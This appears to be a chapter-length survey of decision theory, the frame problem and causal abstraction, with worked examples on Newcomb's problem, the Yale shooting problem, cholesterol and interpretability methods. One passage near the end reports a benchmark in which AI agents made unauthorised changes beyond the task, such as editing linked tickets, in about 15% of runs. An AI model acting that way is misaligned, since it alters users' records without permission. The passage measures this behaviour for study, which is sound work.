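E(a) is the evidential value of act a if the unaffected facts settle whether the agent does a, and C(a) is the act's causal value if they don't. The weight w is the probability that those facts settle whether she does a, given that they leave a possible. In the bet about the past, w is 1, so the agent keeps her arm down.

In Newcomb's problem, Kment's rule recommends taking one box if the agent is certain that the unaffected facts settle her choice, and both if she is certain that they don't. Between these extremes, even a small probability that they do can be enough to favour one box. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to make either choice, and the predictor is 99% accurate whichever she makes. The evidential part of the rule favours one box by $979,000, and the causal part favours both by $1,000. The rule therefore recommends one box if w, the weight on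 the evidential part, is more than 1/980. This corresponds to an initial probability of about 0.2% that the unaffected facts settle her choice, so in this case the rule recommends one box to almost anyone who takes determinism seriously.

If the agent is certain of determinism, the rule agrees with evidential decision theory in every case. This is awkward in the smoking lesion case, because under the rule she should then give up smoking unless the tickle defence works, even though smoking has no effect on cancer. Kment also has to restrict the principle that an act is better if it has a better outcome in every state that the agent can't affect. He argues that the restriction has independent reasons behind it. Ahmed's bets provide one, because an act and a state may each be possible on its own but impossible together.

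### Scoring decision theories across a population

Sjölander argues that debates about which decision theory is best make little progress because people rarely say what "best" means. He proposes scoring each theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker imposed it on everyone, for example through education. In intervention notation, the score of theory d is E(U | do(D = d)), where D is the theory people follow and U is their utility.

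He compares evidential and causal decision theory with his own personal decision theory, which tells each agent to choose the act that would give that particular agent the highest utility. His results rely on two assumptions:

- People have correct beliefs about the quantities that their theory uses.
- The theory affects their utility only through the acts it recommends.

Under these assumptions, causal decision theory scores at least as well as any theory that tells everyone to do the same thing. This includes evidential decision theory, since both theories use averages for the whole population. With the earlier numbers for the smoking lesion, everyone would smoke under causal decision theory, for an average of −12.5, and abstain under evidential decision theory, for an average of −17.5.

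Sjölander also proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory. Suppose smoking is better for 60% of people and abstaining for the other 40%, and each person's utility is 1 if they make the better choice and 0 otherwise. Causal decision theory tells everyone to smoke, so the average utility is 0.6. Under personal decision theory, everyone makes the better choice, and the average is 1.

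But this result follows largely from the first assumption, that people who follow personal decision theory know exactly how each act would turn out for them, while those who follow causal decision theory know only the population average. In Lewis's version of causal decision theory, P(K) represents what the agent believes about her own situation. If she knew that smoking was better for her, she would give that dependency hypothesis probability 1 and make the same choice as under personal decision theory.

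Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption if the predictor can detect which theory people follow. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect people to take both boxes when everyone follows causal rather than evidential decision theory. Assuming that people follow these theories' usual recommendations, causal decision theory scores higher if

Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

If the predictor uses only people's age, sex and education, imposing a theory doesn't change its predictions, so Δ is 0 and causal decision theory scores $1,000 higher. If the predictor adapts and remains 99% accurate, Δ is 0.98, and evidential decision theory scores $990,000 while causal decision theory scores $11,000.

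The score also depends on a choice of what to set and what to hold fixed, so it is less neutral than it looks. Imposing a theory changes something that comes before the act, much as setting an agent's physical makeup does in Salamon's second option, so the prediction can change along with the act. A causal decision theorist can accept that a policy-maker should teach people to take one box if this would change the predictions, and still hold that someone already facing the boxes should take both.

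## The frame problem: what an action leaves unchanged

In causal decision theory, an agent holds fixed whatever its act doesn't influence. A program that does this has to represent those things, and for almost any act there are far too many to list. For example, a robot that moves a chair doesn't change the chair's colour or the date. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this difficulty while trying to describe actions in logic, and named it the frame problem.

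### Stating what does not happen

McCarthy and Hayes used the situation calculus, a form of logic in which each action leads from one situation to another. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example with two rules:

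- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. It should now be blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the rules. They don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. To exclude this, the programmer has to add frame axioms, which are statements of what an action does not affect:

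- If x had colour c before Move(x, p), it has colour c afterward.
- If x was at position p before Paint(x, c), it is at position p afterward.

M actions and N properties form M × N action-property pairs. Most actions affect few properties, so almost every pair needs a frame axiom. If each of 100 actions changes 5 out of 1,000 properties, the programmer has to write 100,000 − 500 = 99,500 frame axioms.

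It would be much shorter to say once that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this default the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so it can't express this default. Suppose the axioms entail that moving an object never changes its colour, and someone later adds that moving an object into a pot of paint does. The old conclusion still follows, so the axioms now contradict each other. The programmer could write the paint pot into the frame axiom as an exception, but there is no end to the exceptions that might be needed.

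### The Yale shooting problem

Researchers therefore developed nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. In McCarthy's version, a fact is abnormal with respect to an event if the event stops it from being true. Under a single axiom, a fact that holds before an event still holds afterward unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model, meaning every model in which no abnormality could be removed without adding another.

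Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a short story. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots the person. The axioms state that loading makes the gun loaded and that being shot with a loaded gun is fatal. They mention no effects of waiting. There are two minimal models:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Abnormality |
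|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | Shooting ends a life |
| Absurd | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive | Waiting unloads the gun |

Each model has one abnormality that the other lacks, so both are minimal, and it doesn't follow that the person dies. For the same reason, Girard and Triplett's comparison of sets of preserved facts failed to settle what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the button.

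Hanks and McDermott traced the absurd model to reasoning backward in time. If we first assume that the person survives the shot, we have to conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait. We get the intended model by reasoning forward from the start and assuming at each step that nothing unusual happens. Yoav Shoham proposed building this into the logic by preferring models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible.

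That gives the right answer here, but Hanks and McDermott note that it might not if several years passed between loading and shooting, since it would then be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. They also object that the answer now comes entirely from the preference for late changes, whereas the original hope was that one general method of minimising would yield sensible conclusions in any domain.

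### One rule for each property

In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a solution that needs only classical logic. Instead of listing what each action leaves alone, the programmer lists everything that can change each property. The result is a successor-state axiom. For the gun, it could be

Loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload),

where do(a, s) is the situation that results from action a in situation s. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it, or it was already loaded and the action was not unloading it. Waiting is neither loading nor unloading, so a loaded gun stays loaded. For the person, the axiom is

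Alive(do(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s)).

Together, these axioms entail that the person dies, because the absurd model violates the first one. In *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus*, Hopkins and Pearl give an even shorter axiom, by which someone is dead after an action if and only if they were already dead or the action was their death.

There are now N axioms. In the earlier example, that is 1,000 instead of 99,500. But an axiom that uses "if and only if" is true only if its list of causes is complete. Someone who discovers the pot of paint has to rewrite the axiom for colour, so the programmer still has to judge that nothing else matters.

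*From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) distinguishes writing down what an action changes and leaves unchanged, which successor-state axioms make easy, from drawing conclusions with that knowledge. To work out the complete state after 10 actions, a program would apply 1,000 axioms 10 times, and most of the 10,000 results would repeat the previous value. Thielscher instead describes how each action updates the state as a whole, which avoids a separate inference for every unchanged fact. With solutions like these available, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical problem as more or less solved.

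### Replacing one mechanism

Actions also have indirect effects. Moving a cup moves the spoon inside it, so a successor-state axiom for the spoon's position has to mention moving the cup and moving the tray the cup stands on. In Pearl's account of intervention, an action replaces one mechanism and leaves the others intact. Simulating the changed model gives the side effects, so they don't have to be listed for each action.

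Pearl contrasts this with STRIPS, a planning language that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971. A STRIPS action lists facts to add and facts to delete, and every other fact stays as it was. STRIPS therefore builds in the law of inertia, but applies it to facts instead of mechanisms.

An example from the computer scientist Fangzhen Lin shows the difference. A suitcase is open if and only if both of its locks are open. The right lock is currently open, but the left lock and the suitcase are closed. What happens if someone opens the left lock?

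| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Change as few facts as possible while obeying the law about the locks | Either the suitcase opens or the right lock closes |
| STRIPS, listing only the change to the left lock | Both locks are open but the suitcase is still closed |
| Replace the mechanism for the left lock and simulate | The suitcase opens |

The first method produces a tie because each outcome requires one further change. A STRIPS programmer can get the right answer by listing "the suitcase is open" as an effect of the action whenever the right lock is open, but must do the same for every other action that opens a lock. A causal model covers all of these actions with one equation, suitcase = left lock and right lock.

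A causal model can also predict the results of interventions that its designer never considered. If a model has 20 two-valued variables, each can be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone, so there are 3²⁰ − 1 (about 3.5 billion) possible interventions. The model needs only 20 equations to predict the results of all of them.

The right lock stays open because the equation determines the suitcase from the locks and not the other way around. Ordinary logical formulas don't record this direction. Pearl gives the example of two circuits with inputs X and Z:

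- Y = X or Z, and W = not Y.
- W = neither X nor Z, and Y = not W.

When no one intervenes, the two circuits always have the same values of Y and W. But if someone forces Y to be 0, W becomes 1 in the first circuit and doesn't change in the second.

This approach assumes that each variable has exactly one mechanism, so that naming the variable is enough to identify what the action replaces. Pearl acknowledges that not every set of equations meets this condition, and mentions a voltage divider as an exception. Suppose a 12-volt battery is connected to a 4-ohm and an 8-ohm resistor in series, so that the voltages across them are 4 and 8. Someone could raise the first voltage to 6 by replacing the first resistor with an 8-ohm one, which would make the second voltage 6, or by replacing the battery with an 18-volt one, which would make the second voltage 12. "Set the first voltage to 6" doesn't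 specify which change to make, so it doesn't determine the second voltage.

Pearl argues that the assumption usually fits how people think, because they understand instructions such as "raise taxes" without asking which mechanism to change. This is evidence about human concepts, so it doesn't guarantee that the variables a machine learns from data will each have one mechanism.

Hopkins and Pearl identify another limitation of causal models, which concerns persistence. In one story, a man blows out a candle that had only five minutes of wax left, and an hour later the room is dark. In another, a man sets an alarm that his wife would otherwise have set for the same time, and it rings. The two stories have causal models of the same form, yet people tend to say that setting the alarm caused it to ring, but not that blowing out the candle caused the room to be dark an hour later. Hopkins and Pearl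 attribute this to the difference between an event and a lasting condition, which causal models don't represent. They therefore combine causal models with the situation calculus, which can represent it.

### Knowing which facts are relevant

All these solutions rely on someone to decide which facts and influences to include. Philosophers have used "frame problem" for the wider question of how a reasoner can know which beliefs to reconsider without checking them all. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to deal with a ticking bomb but is still listing the implications it has found irrelevant when the bomb goes off.

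A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea must update its belief about where the cup is, but it can ignore the temperature of the room. Most programs apply what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which is to update what the action is known to change and leave everything else alone. This is fast, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the robot will now be wrong about where the spoon is. Jerry Fodor objected that the robot has no way to know when it has finished revising its beliefs, which he called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

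A causal graph would narrow the search, because only the effects of moving the cup can change. The robot could follow the arrows from the cup to the spoon and ignore everything else, but only if somebody has put the spoon in the graph.

Hubert Dreyfus argued that having a robot consider only what is relevant to its situation leads to a regress. Moving a cup matters to a robot making tea because the cup can now be filled, and to a robot cleaning the cupboard because the shelf is now clear. The robot must therefore recognise which situation it is in before it can tell which features are relevant. But it recognises the situation by its relevant features, and picking those out requires a broader context.

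Fodor argued that no fact can be ruled out as irrelevant in advance. For example, a neighbour's holiday plans usually don't affect making tea, but they do if the neighbour has borrowed the teapot. He concluded that general reasoning can draw on any belief a person has, and that this is a fundamental obstacle to explaining such reasoning as computation.

The main reply is that people don't solve this problem perfectly either. Novice chess players, for example, overlook consequences they have all the information they need to foresee. According to theories of bounded rationality, a rational agent has limited time and memory, so it can reasonably use shortcuts that usually work and stop before it has considered everything. Fodor answered that a shortcut has to include some facts and exclude others, and that appealing to human limitations doesn't explain how to decide which facts to include. A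 search engine needs only a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone first has to realise that they matter to the question.

Fodor can fairly ask for an explanation of why human shortcuts work so well, but his answer doesn't show that such an explanation is impossible or that a machine needs one to perform well. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, accept that their account of how people select information doesn't solve the problem as Fodor defines it. They think that he framed it wrongly and that their account helps with the concerns behind it.

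### Fridgeons

Fodor also questioned the law of inertia, whose usual justification is that most things don't change when someone acts. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Switching on the fridge then turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, so this ordinary action changes an astronomical number of properties.

The logic handles fridgeons easily, since one short formula describes the switch's effect on all of them. It is harder to justify leaving them out when we count how much has changed. Goodman raised a similar puzzle about induction with the word "grue", which applies to green things before some future time and to blue things after it. At that time, an emerald that stays green stops being grue, and to stay grue it would have to turn blue.

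Less artificial vocabularies can also differ in how many facts an action changes. Suppose a robot shares a room with 50 cups. If it records where each object is in the room, driving to the door changes one fact, its own position. If it records how far each cup is from itself, the same movement can change 50 facts. "Most things stay the same" is therefore true only in some vocabularies. A causal modeller could reply that the fridge has one switch and that being a fridgeon has no mechanism of its own, but this assumes that we have already chosen variables that correspond to mechanisms.

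### Persistence and comparison

The frame problem and the choice of an adjustment set involve holding things fixed in different ways. In the drug example, solving the frame problem means working out which facts about a patient will stay the same after the hospital gives her the drug. Choosing an adjustment set means deciding which past patients to compare to estimate how much the drug helps.

An agent can face one problem without the other. A robot that already knows the effects of all its actions doesn't need to estimate them from records, but it still has to keep track of what stays the same. A hospital that assigns a drug at random can estimate the drug's total effect on recovery without adjustment, but that estimate doesn't show what else the drug changes.

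Pearl's seat-belt example showed that a variable the action leaves unchanged may still be a bad one to adjust for. But solving the frame problem and choosing adjustment variables both require knowing what the action affects.

### Language models

Programmers don't normally write successor-state axioms for an agent built on a language model, so the agent has to use its training and its prompt to infer what an action leaves unchanged. *ProRAC* (2025) reports that language models asked to update a description after an action sometimes change the state of unrelated objects. When an action affects several objects, the models sometimes update only some of those objects and miss the indirect effects.

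The number of objects to track doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy did not fall when the researchers added objects, although some models did worse after longer series of changes. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models and found that they combine the relevant information only when the question becomes clear, rather than updating a description of the world step by step. The models represent an object's removal with a fragile tag that suppresses the object globally, which causes predictable errors.

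Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, tested how well models predict both what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. A model controls one character in a simulated world and must predict every change before its next decision. It also predicts what would follow from a proposed plan or from a different past action. A program checks each answer against the simulation and computes an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and counts an invented change as heavily as a missed one.

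| Model | Until the next decision | Different past action | Proposed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-3.8 Flash | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

If 10 things change and a model predicts 10 changes, a score of 0.5 means 5 of the predictions are right. The scores don't measure the frame problem alone, because the models also have to predict changes that other characters and background processes cause. The prediction tests use only six simulated worlds.

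Some developers have brought back frame axioms in plain English. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to predict what an agent will observe after an action. When a prediction is wrong, the system turns the mistake into a general rule and keeps the rule as long as later observations support it on balance. In two text-based environments, this system predicted observations more accurately than the alternatives with all three language models tested. The prompt in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) lists such rules under the heading "Frame Axioms and Persistence Rules" and instructs the model not to predict changes that they exclude. When a system learns rules from mistakes, developers don't have to write one for almost every pair of action and property, because the system needs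 rules only where the model would otherwise go wrong.

Agents can also cause side effects by doing more than the user asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change an agent made with a list of permitted changes. In one task, the agent should reply to a customer's email but leave a linked internal ticket unchanged.

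Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. The rate was 9.4% when the target was largely isolated, but 22.1% when it belonged to something like a series of meetings or an email thread, and 21.0% when related records were spread across several tools.

Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. This figure overstates how often agents complete a clear request and also do something extra, because it includes ambiguous tasks, where the agent should have asked a question first and the checker counted the goal as met whatever the agent did. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%. Even these cases aren't necessarily failures to predict side effects, since an agent that comments on the internal ticket may know what it is changing and wrongly assume that the user wants the change.

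## How the choice of variables changes what is held fixed

Causal graphs, adjustment sets and frame axioms all start from a list of variables. If a variable lumps together things that work differently, setting it or holding it fixed can mean several different things.

### Total cholesterol

The standard example comes from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which one increases. Suppose each unit of LDL adds 0.2 percentage points to a person's risk and each unit of HDL subtracts 0.3. Raising total cholesterol by 20 units then raises the risk by 4 points if the increase is all LDL, but lowers it by 6 points if it is all HDL.

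Spirtes and Scheines describe setting total cholesterol as an ambiguous intervention. In their example, each of the two kinds of cholesterol is either low or high, and the total is medium when exactly one is high, so setting the total to medium doesn't determine which kind is high.

| LDL | HDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
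| High | Low | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| Low | High | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

The average risk is about 48%. Setting everyone's total to medium could raise the risk to 80% or lower it to 10%, depending on the intervention. Among people who already have a medium total, the risk is (32 × 80 + 12 × 10)/44 = 61%, which neither intervention would produce. Holding the total fixed is just as ambiguous, because two people with the same medium total can have very different risks.

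A randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because it would give one figure with no sign that the figure depended on which drug or diet the researchers had used. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) recounts that some real diet trials found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) suggests that there may be no adequate causal graph containing only total cholesterol and heart disease, even though the two are correlated.

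### When a coarse variable is good enough

Spirtes and Scheines also describe a case in which the total works well. The risk is now 10% if both kinds are low, 30% if either one is high and 80% if both are. Setting the total to medium therefore gives a 30% risk, whichever kind is high. A causal abstraction maps a detailed causal model to a coarser one and preserves the effects of interventions in this way, so detailed interventions that count as the same coarse intervention must have the same coarse effects.

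Rubenstein and colleagues make this precise with two maps. The first, τ, turns each detailed state into a coarse one. The second, ω, turns each allowed detailed intervention into a coarse one. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(P(detailed state | do(i))) = P(coarse state | do(ω(i))).

Intervening and then summarising must give the same probabilities as summarising and then intervening. The map ω from detailed to coarse interventions must also cover every coarse intervention, and if one detailed intervention extends another, its coarse counterpart must extend the other's.

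The second cholesterol case passes this test:

- τ replaces LDL and HDL with their total and keeps heart disease.
- ω turns "set both LDL and HDL" into "set the total", and "do nothing" into "do nothing".
- Both ways of setting the total to medium give a 30% risk, as the coarse model predicts. Setting both kinds low gives 10%, and setting both high gives 80%.
- If nobody intervenes, both models give an average risk of 0.48 × 10 + 0.44 × 30 + 0.08 × 80 = 24.4%.

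The first case fails at the third step, because no single prediction can match both 80% and 10%.

The result also depends on which interventions are allowed. Setting only LDL would break the match even in the second case, because HDL would still vary and the total would have no definite value. But the first case passes if people only ever reach a medium total by raising LDL. The coarse model would then be right only about that method.

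Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, consider exact transformation too permissive. They describe one model in which X₂ copies X₁ and another in which the two are unrelated. Suppose the only allowed interventions are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, although they describe different causal structures. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a series of stricter notions:

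| Notion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| τ-abstraction | The models agree for every setting of the noise terms, τ determines which interventions correspond, and every coarse state has a detailed counterpart |
| Strong abstraction | The models also agree under all corresponding interventions, and these include every possible coarse intervention |
| Constructive abstraction | Each coarse variable also summarises its own separate group of detailed variables |

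Agreement for every setting of the noise terms is stronger than agreement in probability. If high LDL alone and high HDL alone each make 30% of people ill, but not the same 30%, total cholesterol passes Rubenstein and colleagues' test because the percentages match. It fails Beckers and Halpern's test because whether a particular person falls ill depends on whether LDL or HDL raises the total. As with the two smoking models that no experiment can tell apart, this difference matters for questions about a particular person but not for the average risk.

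Strong abstraction can be too strict a requirement. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object's velocity, height and mass, which a coarse model summarises as kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass changes both energies, but every combination of energies remains possible, so it counts as doing nothing under τ, the mapping from the detailed model to the coarse one. The energies are still useful coarse variables if the modeller rules out setting the mass by itself.

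### Losing a confounder by recording it coarsely

A valid adjustment set can become invalid when someone records its variables in less detail. Suppose a hospital grades infections as mild, moderate or severe, and severity is the only confounder. A drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in every grade.

| Severity | Treated patients | Untreated patients | Recovery with drug | Recovery without |
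|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 400 | 90% | 80% |
| Moderate | 50 | 200 | 80% | 70% |
| Severe | 200 | 50 | 30% | 20% |

Now suppose the records merge moderate and severe cases into "serious". Of the 250 treated serious cases, 40 + 60 = 100 recovered (40%). Of the 250 untreated ones, 140 + 10 = 150 recovered (60%). Mild and serious cases each make up half of all patients, so adjusting for the recorded severity gives an effect of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5 percentage points, and the drug now looks harmful.

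Merging mild and moderate cases instead does not change the estimated effect. Doctors treated 20% of patients in each grade, so treated and untreated patients in the merged group have the same mix of grades. In that group, 86.7% of treated patients and 76.7% of untreated patients recover, a difference of 10 points as before. In general, merging two values of a confounder is harmless if people with either value are equally likely to be treated, or if the two groups do as well as each other under each action.

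Conditioning on recorded severity leaves the back-door path partly open, because it is only a summary of the confounder. The causal graph doesn't show this problem if "severity" is drawn with arrows to the drug and to recovery, since a variable in that position satisfies the back-door criterion.

Coarsening the action causes a different problem by making the action ambiguous. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which two insurance companies sell the same three plans, two cheap and one expensive. The approval rate for claims is 90% under one cheap plan and 10% under the other, so the effect of "buy a cheap plan" depends on which one the customer buys. The plan with the 90% rate makes up 80% of cheap-plan sales at the first company and 20% at the second. Customers with cheap plans therefore have 74% of their claims approved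 at the first company and 26% at the second.

In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the coarse model, the company still affects approval among people who all have "a cheap plan", so the model needs a direct arrow from company to approval. If the first company also sold fewer cheap plans overall, the company would be a confounder in the coarse model, although it isn't one in the detailed model.

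Xia and Bareinboim handle such cases by treating the lost detail as noise. Setting the plan to "cheap" then means drawing one of the cheap plans at random. If each company keeps its current proportions and has half the customers, 50% of claims under cheap plans succeed. That forecast is reasonable for a regulator who can only require cheap plans, but not for a customer who can choose between the two.

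### Adjusting for whole clusters

An analyst may know how groups of variables are related without knowing how the variables within each group are related. Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs*, represent this knowledge with a cluster graph. The graph has one node for each group, an arrow from one group to another if any member of the first directly affects any member of the second, and a dashed two-headed arrow between two groups if a hidden variable affects members of both.

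Standard methods don't apply if grouping the variables creates a loop in the cluster graph. Anand and colleagues consider whether lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, prevents strokes. The analyst has records of age, blood pressure, other illnesses, medication history and sleep quality. Grouping the first four is fine. But suppose the analyst puts sleep quality and blood pressure in one group and the other three variables in a second. The drug affects sleep, blood pressure affects other illnesses, and medication history affects who gets the drug, so the cluster graph runs from the drug to the first group, on to the second and back to the drug. Yvernes (2025) gives a separate criterion for graphs with loops in *Note on the identification of total effect in Cluster-DAGs with cycles*.

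If the cluster graph has no loops, an analyst can safely adjust for a whole cluster that satisfies the back-door criterion in that graph, without knowing what happens inside the cluster. Anand and colleagues proved that if clusters block every path between two others in the cluster graph, they also do so in every detailed graph that fits it.

Conditioning on the cluster may not be safe if one hidden variable links the cluster to the action and another links it to the outcome. The cluster can then behave like seat-belt use in Pearl's smoking example, where conditioning opens a path between the two hidden variables. If the cluster also affects the outcome directly, not conditioning on it may leave a back-door path open, so neither choice is guaranteed to work.

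Sometimes the grouping itself creates this difficulty. Suppose one hidden variable affects both the drug and diet, and another affects both exercise and recovery. Exercise also affects recovery, but diet and exercise are unrelated. In the detailed graph, nothing confounds the drug with recovery, so the raw comparison is correct. Once diet and exercise are merged into a single "lifestyle" node, a back-door path seems to run through it, and the effect is no longer identifiable from the graph. Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification*, look for groupings that avoid this problem. One of their conditions is that each direct cause of a cluster must have a causal path through it to each of the cluster's direct effects. The lifestyle cluster fails this condition because the hidden cause of diet has no causal path through the cluster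 to recovery.

*From Local to Cluster* (2026) defines intervening on a cluster as setting every one of its members. Clustering LDL and HDL therefore avoids the ambiguity that comes from adding them into total cholesterol. But adjusting for a cluster requires enough data on every combination of its members, and a cluster of 10 two-valued variables has 1,024 combinations.

### Variables related by definition

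If a list of variables contains both a total and all its parts, none of them can change while all the others are held fixed. Suppose each unit of LDL raises risk by 0.2 points and each unit of HDL lowers it by 0.3, and an analyst studies LDL while adjusting for total cholesterol. Among people with the same total, those with one more unit of LDL have one less unit of HDL, so their risk is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 points higher, not 0.2. The analyst has measured the effect of replacing HDL with LDL. Adjusting for HDL as well leaves nothing to compare, because people with the same total and the same HDL also have the same LDL.

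Beckers and Halpern imagine a 100-by-100 grid of black or white pixels and two coarse variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500. Setting one count can therefore limit the values the other can take. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, for example, at least 2,500 in the left half must be black. Replacing both counts with the number of black pixels in the combined area removes the problem.

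The philosopher James Woodward proposed criteria for choosing variables in his 2016 paper "The problem of variable choice". He recommends variables that are clear targets for intervention and have unambiguous effects. He also recommends that variables satisfy independent fixability, which means that definitions and logic allow each variable to take any of its values whatever values the others have. Other things being equal, he prefers variables that give a graph with few arrows.

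Total cholesterol fails the requirement of unambiguous effects when LDL and HDL work differently, because the effect of changing the total depends on which part changes. A list that includes the total and both parts fails the requirement that each variable can be fixed independently, because the parts determine the total. A list that contains both the fridge switch and Fodor's fridgeons also fails this second requirement. So does a list that contains the outputs of an agent's algorithm and of an exact copy, if those outputs are one mathematical fact, which is why functional decision theory changes them together.

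These criteria are guides, and convenient variables may not meet them. A robot might naturally record the position of each domino on a table as a separate variable, although two dominoes can't be in the same place. *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (Cohen, 2022) uses this example to argue that a learning system shouldn't always look for variables that can take every combination of values.

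### When an action sets one variable

A robot acts by sending commands to its motors, and these may change many things, so it can't simply set a variable. Cohen therefore describes an action as a change from one complete state of the world to another. Some process then unfolds, such as dominoes falling, and the variables record how it ends. Two diets that produce the same total cholesterol are different actions, so there is no ambiguity about what the agent did.

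The remaining question is whether an action amounts to setting one variable. Cohen's account has two main requirements:

1. The variable ends up with the chosen value whatever state the agent started from.
2. The action replaces the mechanism for that variable and leaves the mechanisms for the others intact.

A mechanism here is a rule for predicting one variable from others that stays reliable when the agent acts differently. Suppose three dominoes stand in a row and the robot is about to push the first. The second falls if and only if the first does, and the third falls if and only if the second does. If the robot clamps the second domino upright, it sets one variable and changes only that domino's mechanism, because the third still falls if and only if the second does. If the robot's arm also pushes the third domino out of line, the third no longer depends on the second, and the robot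 has changed two mechanisms.

By the same standard, a diet that gives everyone high LDL and low HDL sets total cholesterol to medium and also raises the risk of heart disease that a medium total predicts, from 61% to 80%.

Whether an action passes depends on the situation. If the robot pushes the last domino back towards the first, the arrows between the dominoes reverse, so no single graph covers everything it can do. Cohen's account defines what an agent needs to learn but includes no method for learning it.

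### Approximate and learned variables

Few coarse variables preserve every effect exactly, so researchers have defined approximate versions of causal abstraction. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) builds on Beckers and Halpern's definitions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls a simple causal model an η-faithful interpretation of part of a neural network if the model abstracts that part and the outputs of the two differ by less than η.

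The acceptable error depends on the decision. If a coarse model's prediction for each action can be wrong by up to η, the predicted difference between two actions can be wrong by up to 2η. To be sure of ranking a drug with a 10-point benefit above no treatment, a hospital would need each prediction to be wrong by less than 5 points.

Methods that learn coarse variables from data need further assumptions. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) assumes that effects on a coarse variable don't cancel. Suppose a drug raises LDL by 5 units and lowers HDL by 5. Total cholesterol stays the same, so a coarse graph would show no arrow from the drug to the total. But with the earlier figures, the drug raises the risk of heart disease by 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 points.

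Researchers also use causal abstraction to test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. They usually proceed as follows:

1. Propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular.
2. Train an alignment map, which translates the network's internal activity into new coordinates, some of which are meant to represent that variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, copy those coordinates from one run into the other and leave the remaining coordinates alone.
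4. Check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy. A high score does not by itself show that the network uses the proposed variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with unrestricted alignment maps, almost any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. Their proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different internal states and that, for every possible output, each layer has a state that produces it. A flexible enough map can then recover the original inputs from the copied coordinates, compute the algorithm's output and select a state that produces it, so the map performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

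Sutter and colleagues also observed this in practice, in language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to identify who receives an object. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the correct answer is "Juana". Only the two largest models learned the task. With complex nonlinear maps, the proposed algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of every size, with random weights. With linear maps, the fit was close to perfect only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

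One possible reply is that the theorem relies on extreme overfitting. It guarantees that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this, but they measured accuracy on examples not used to train the maps, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

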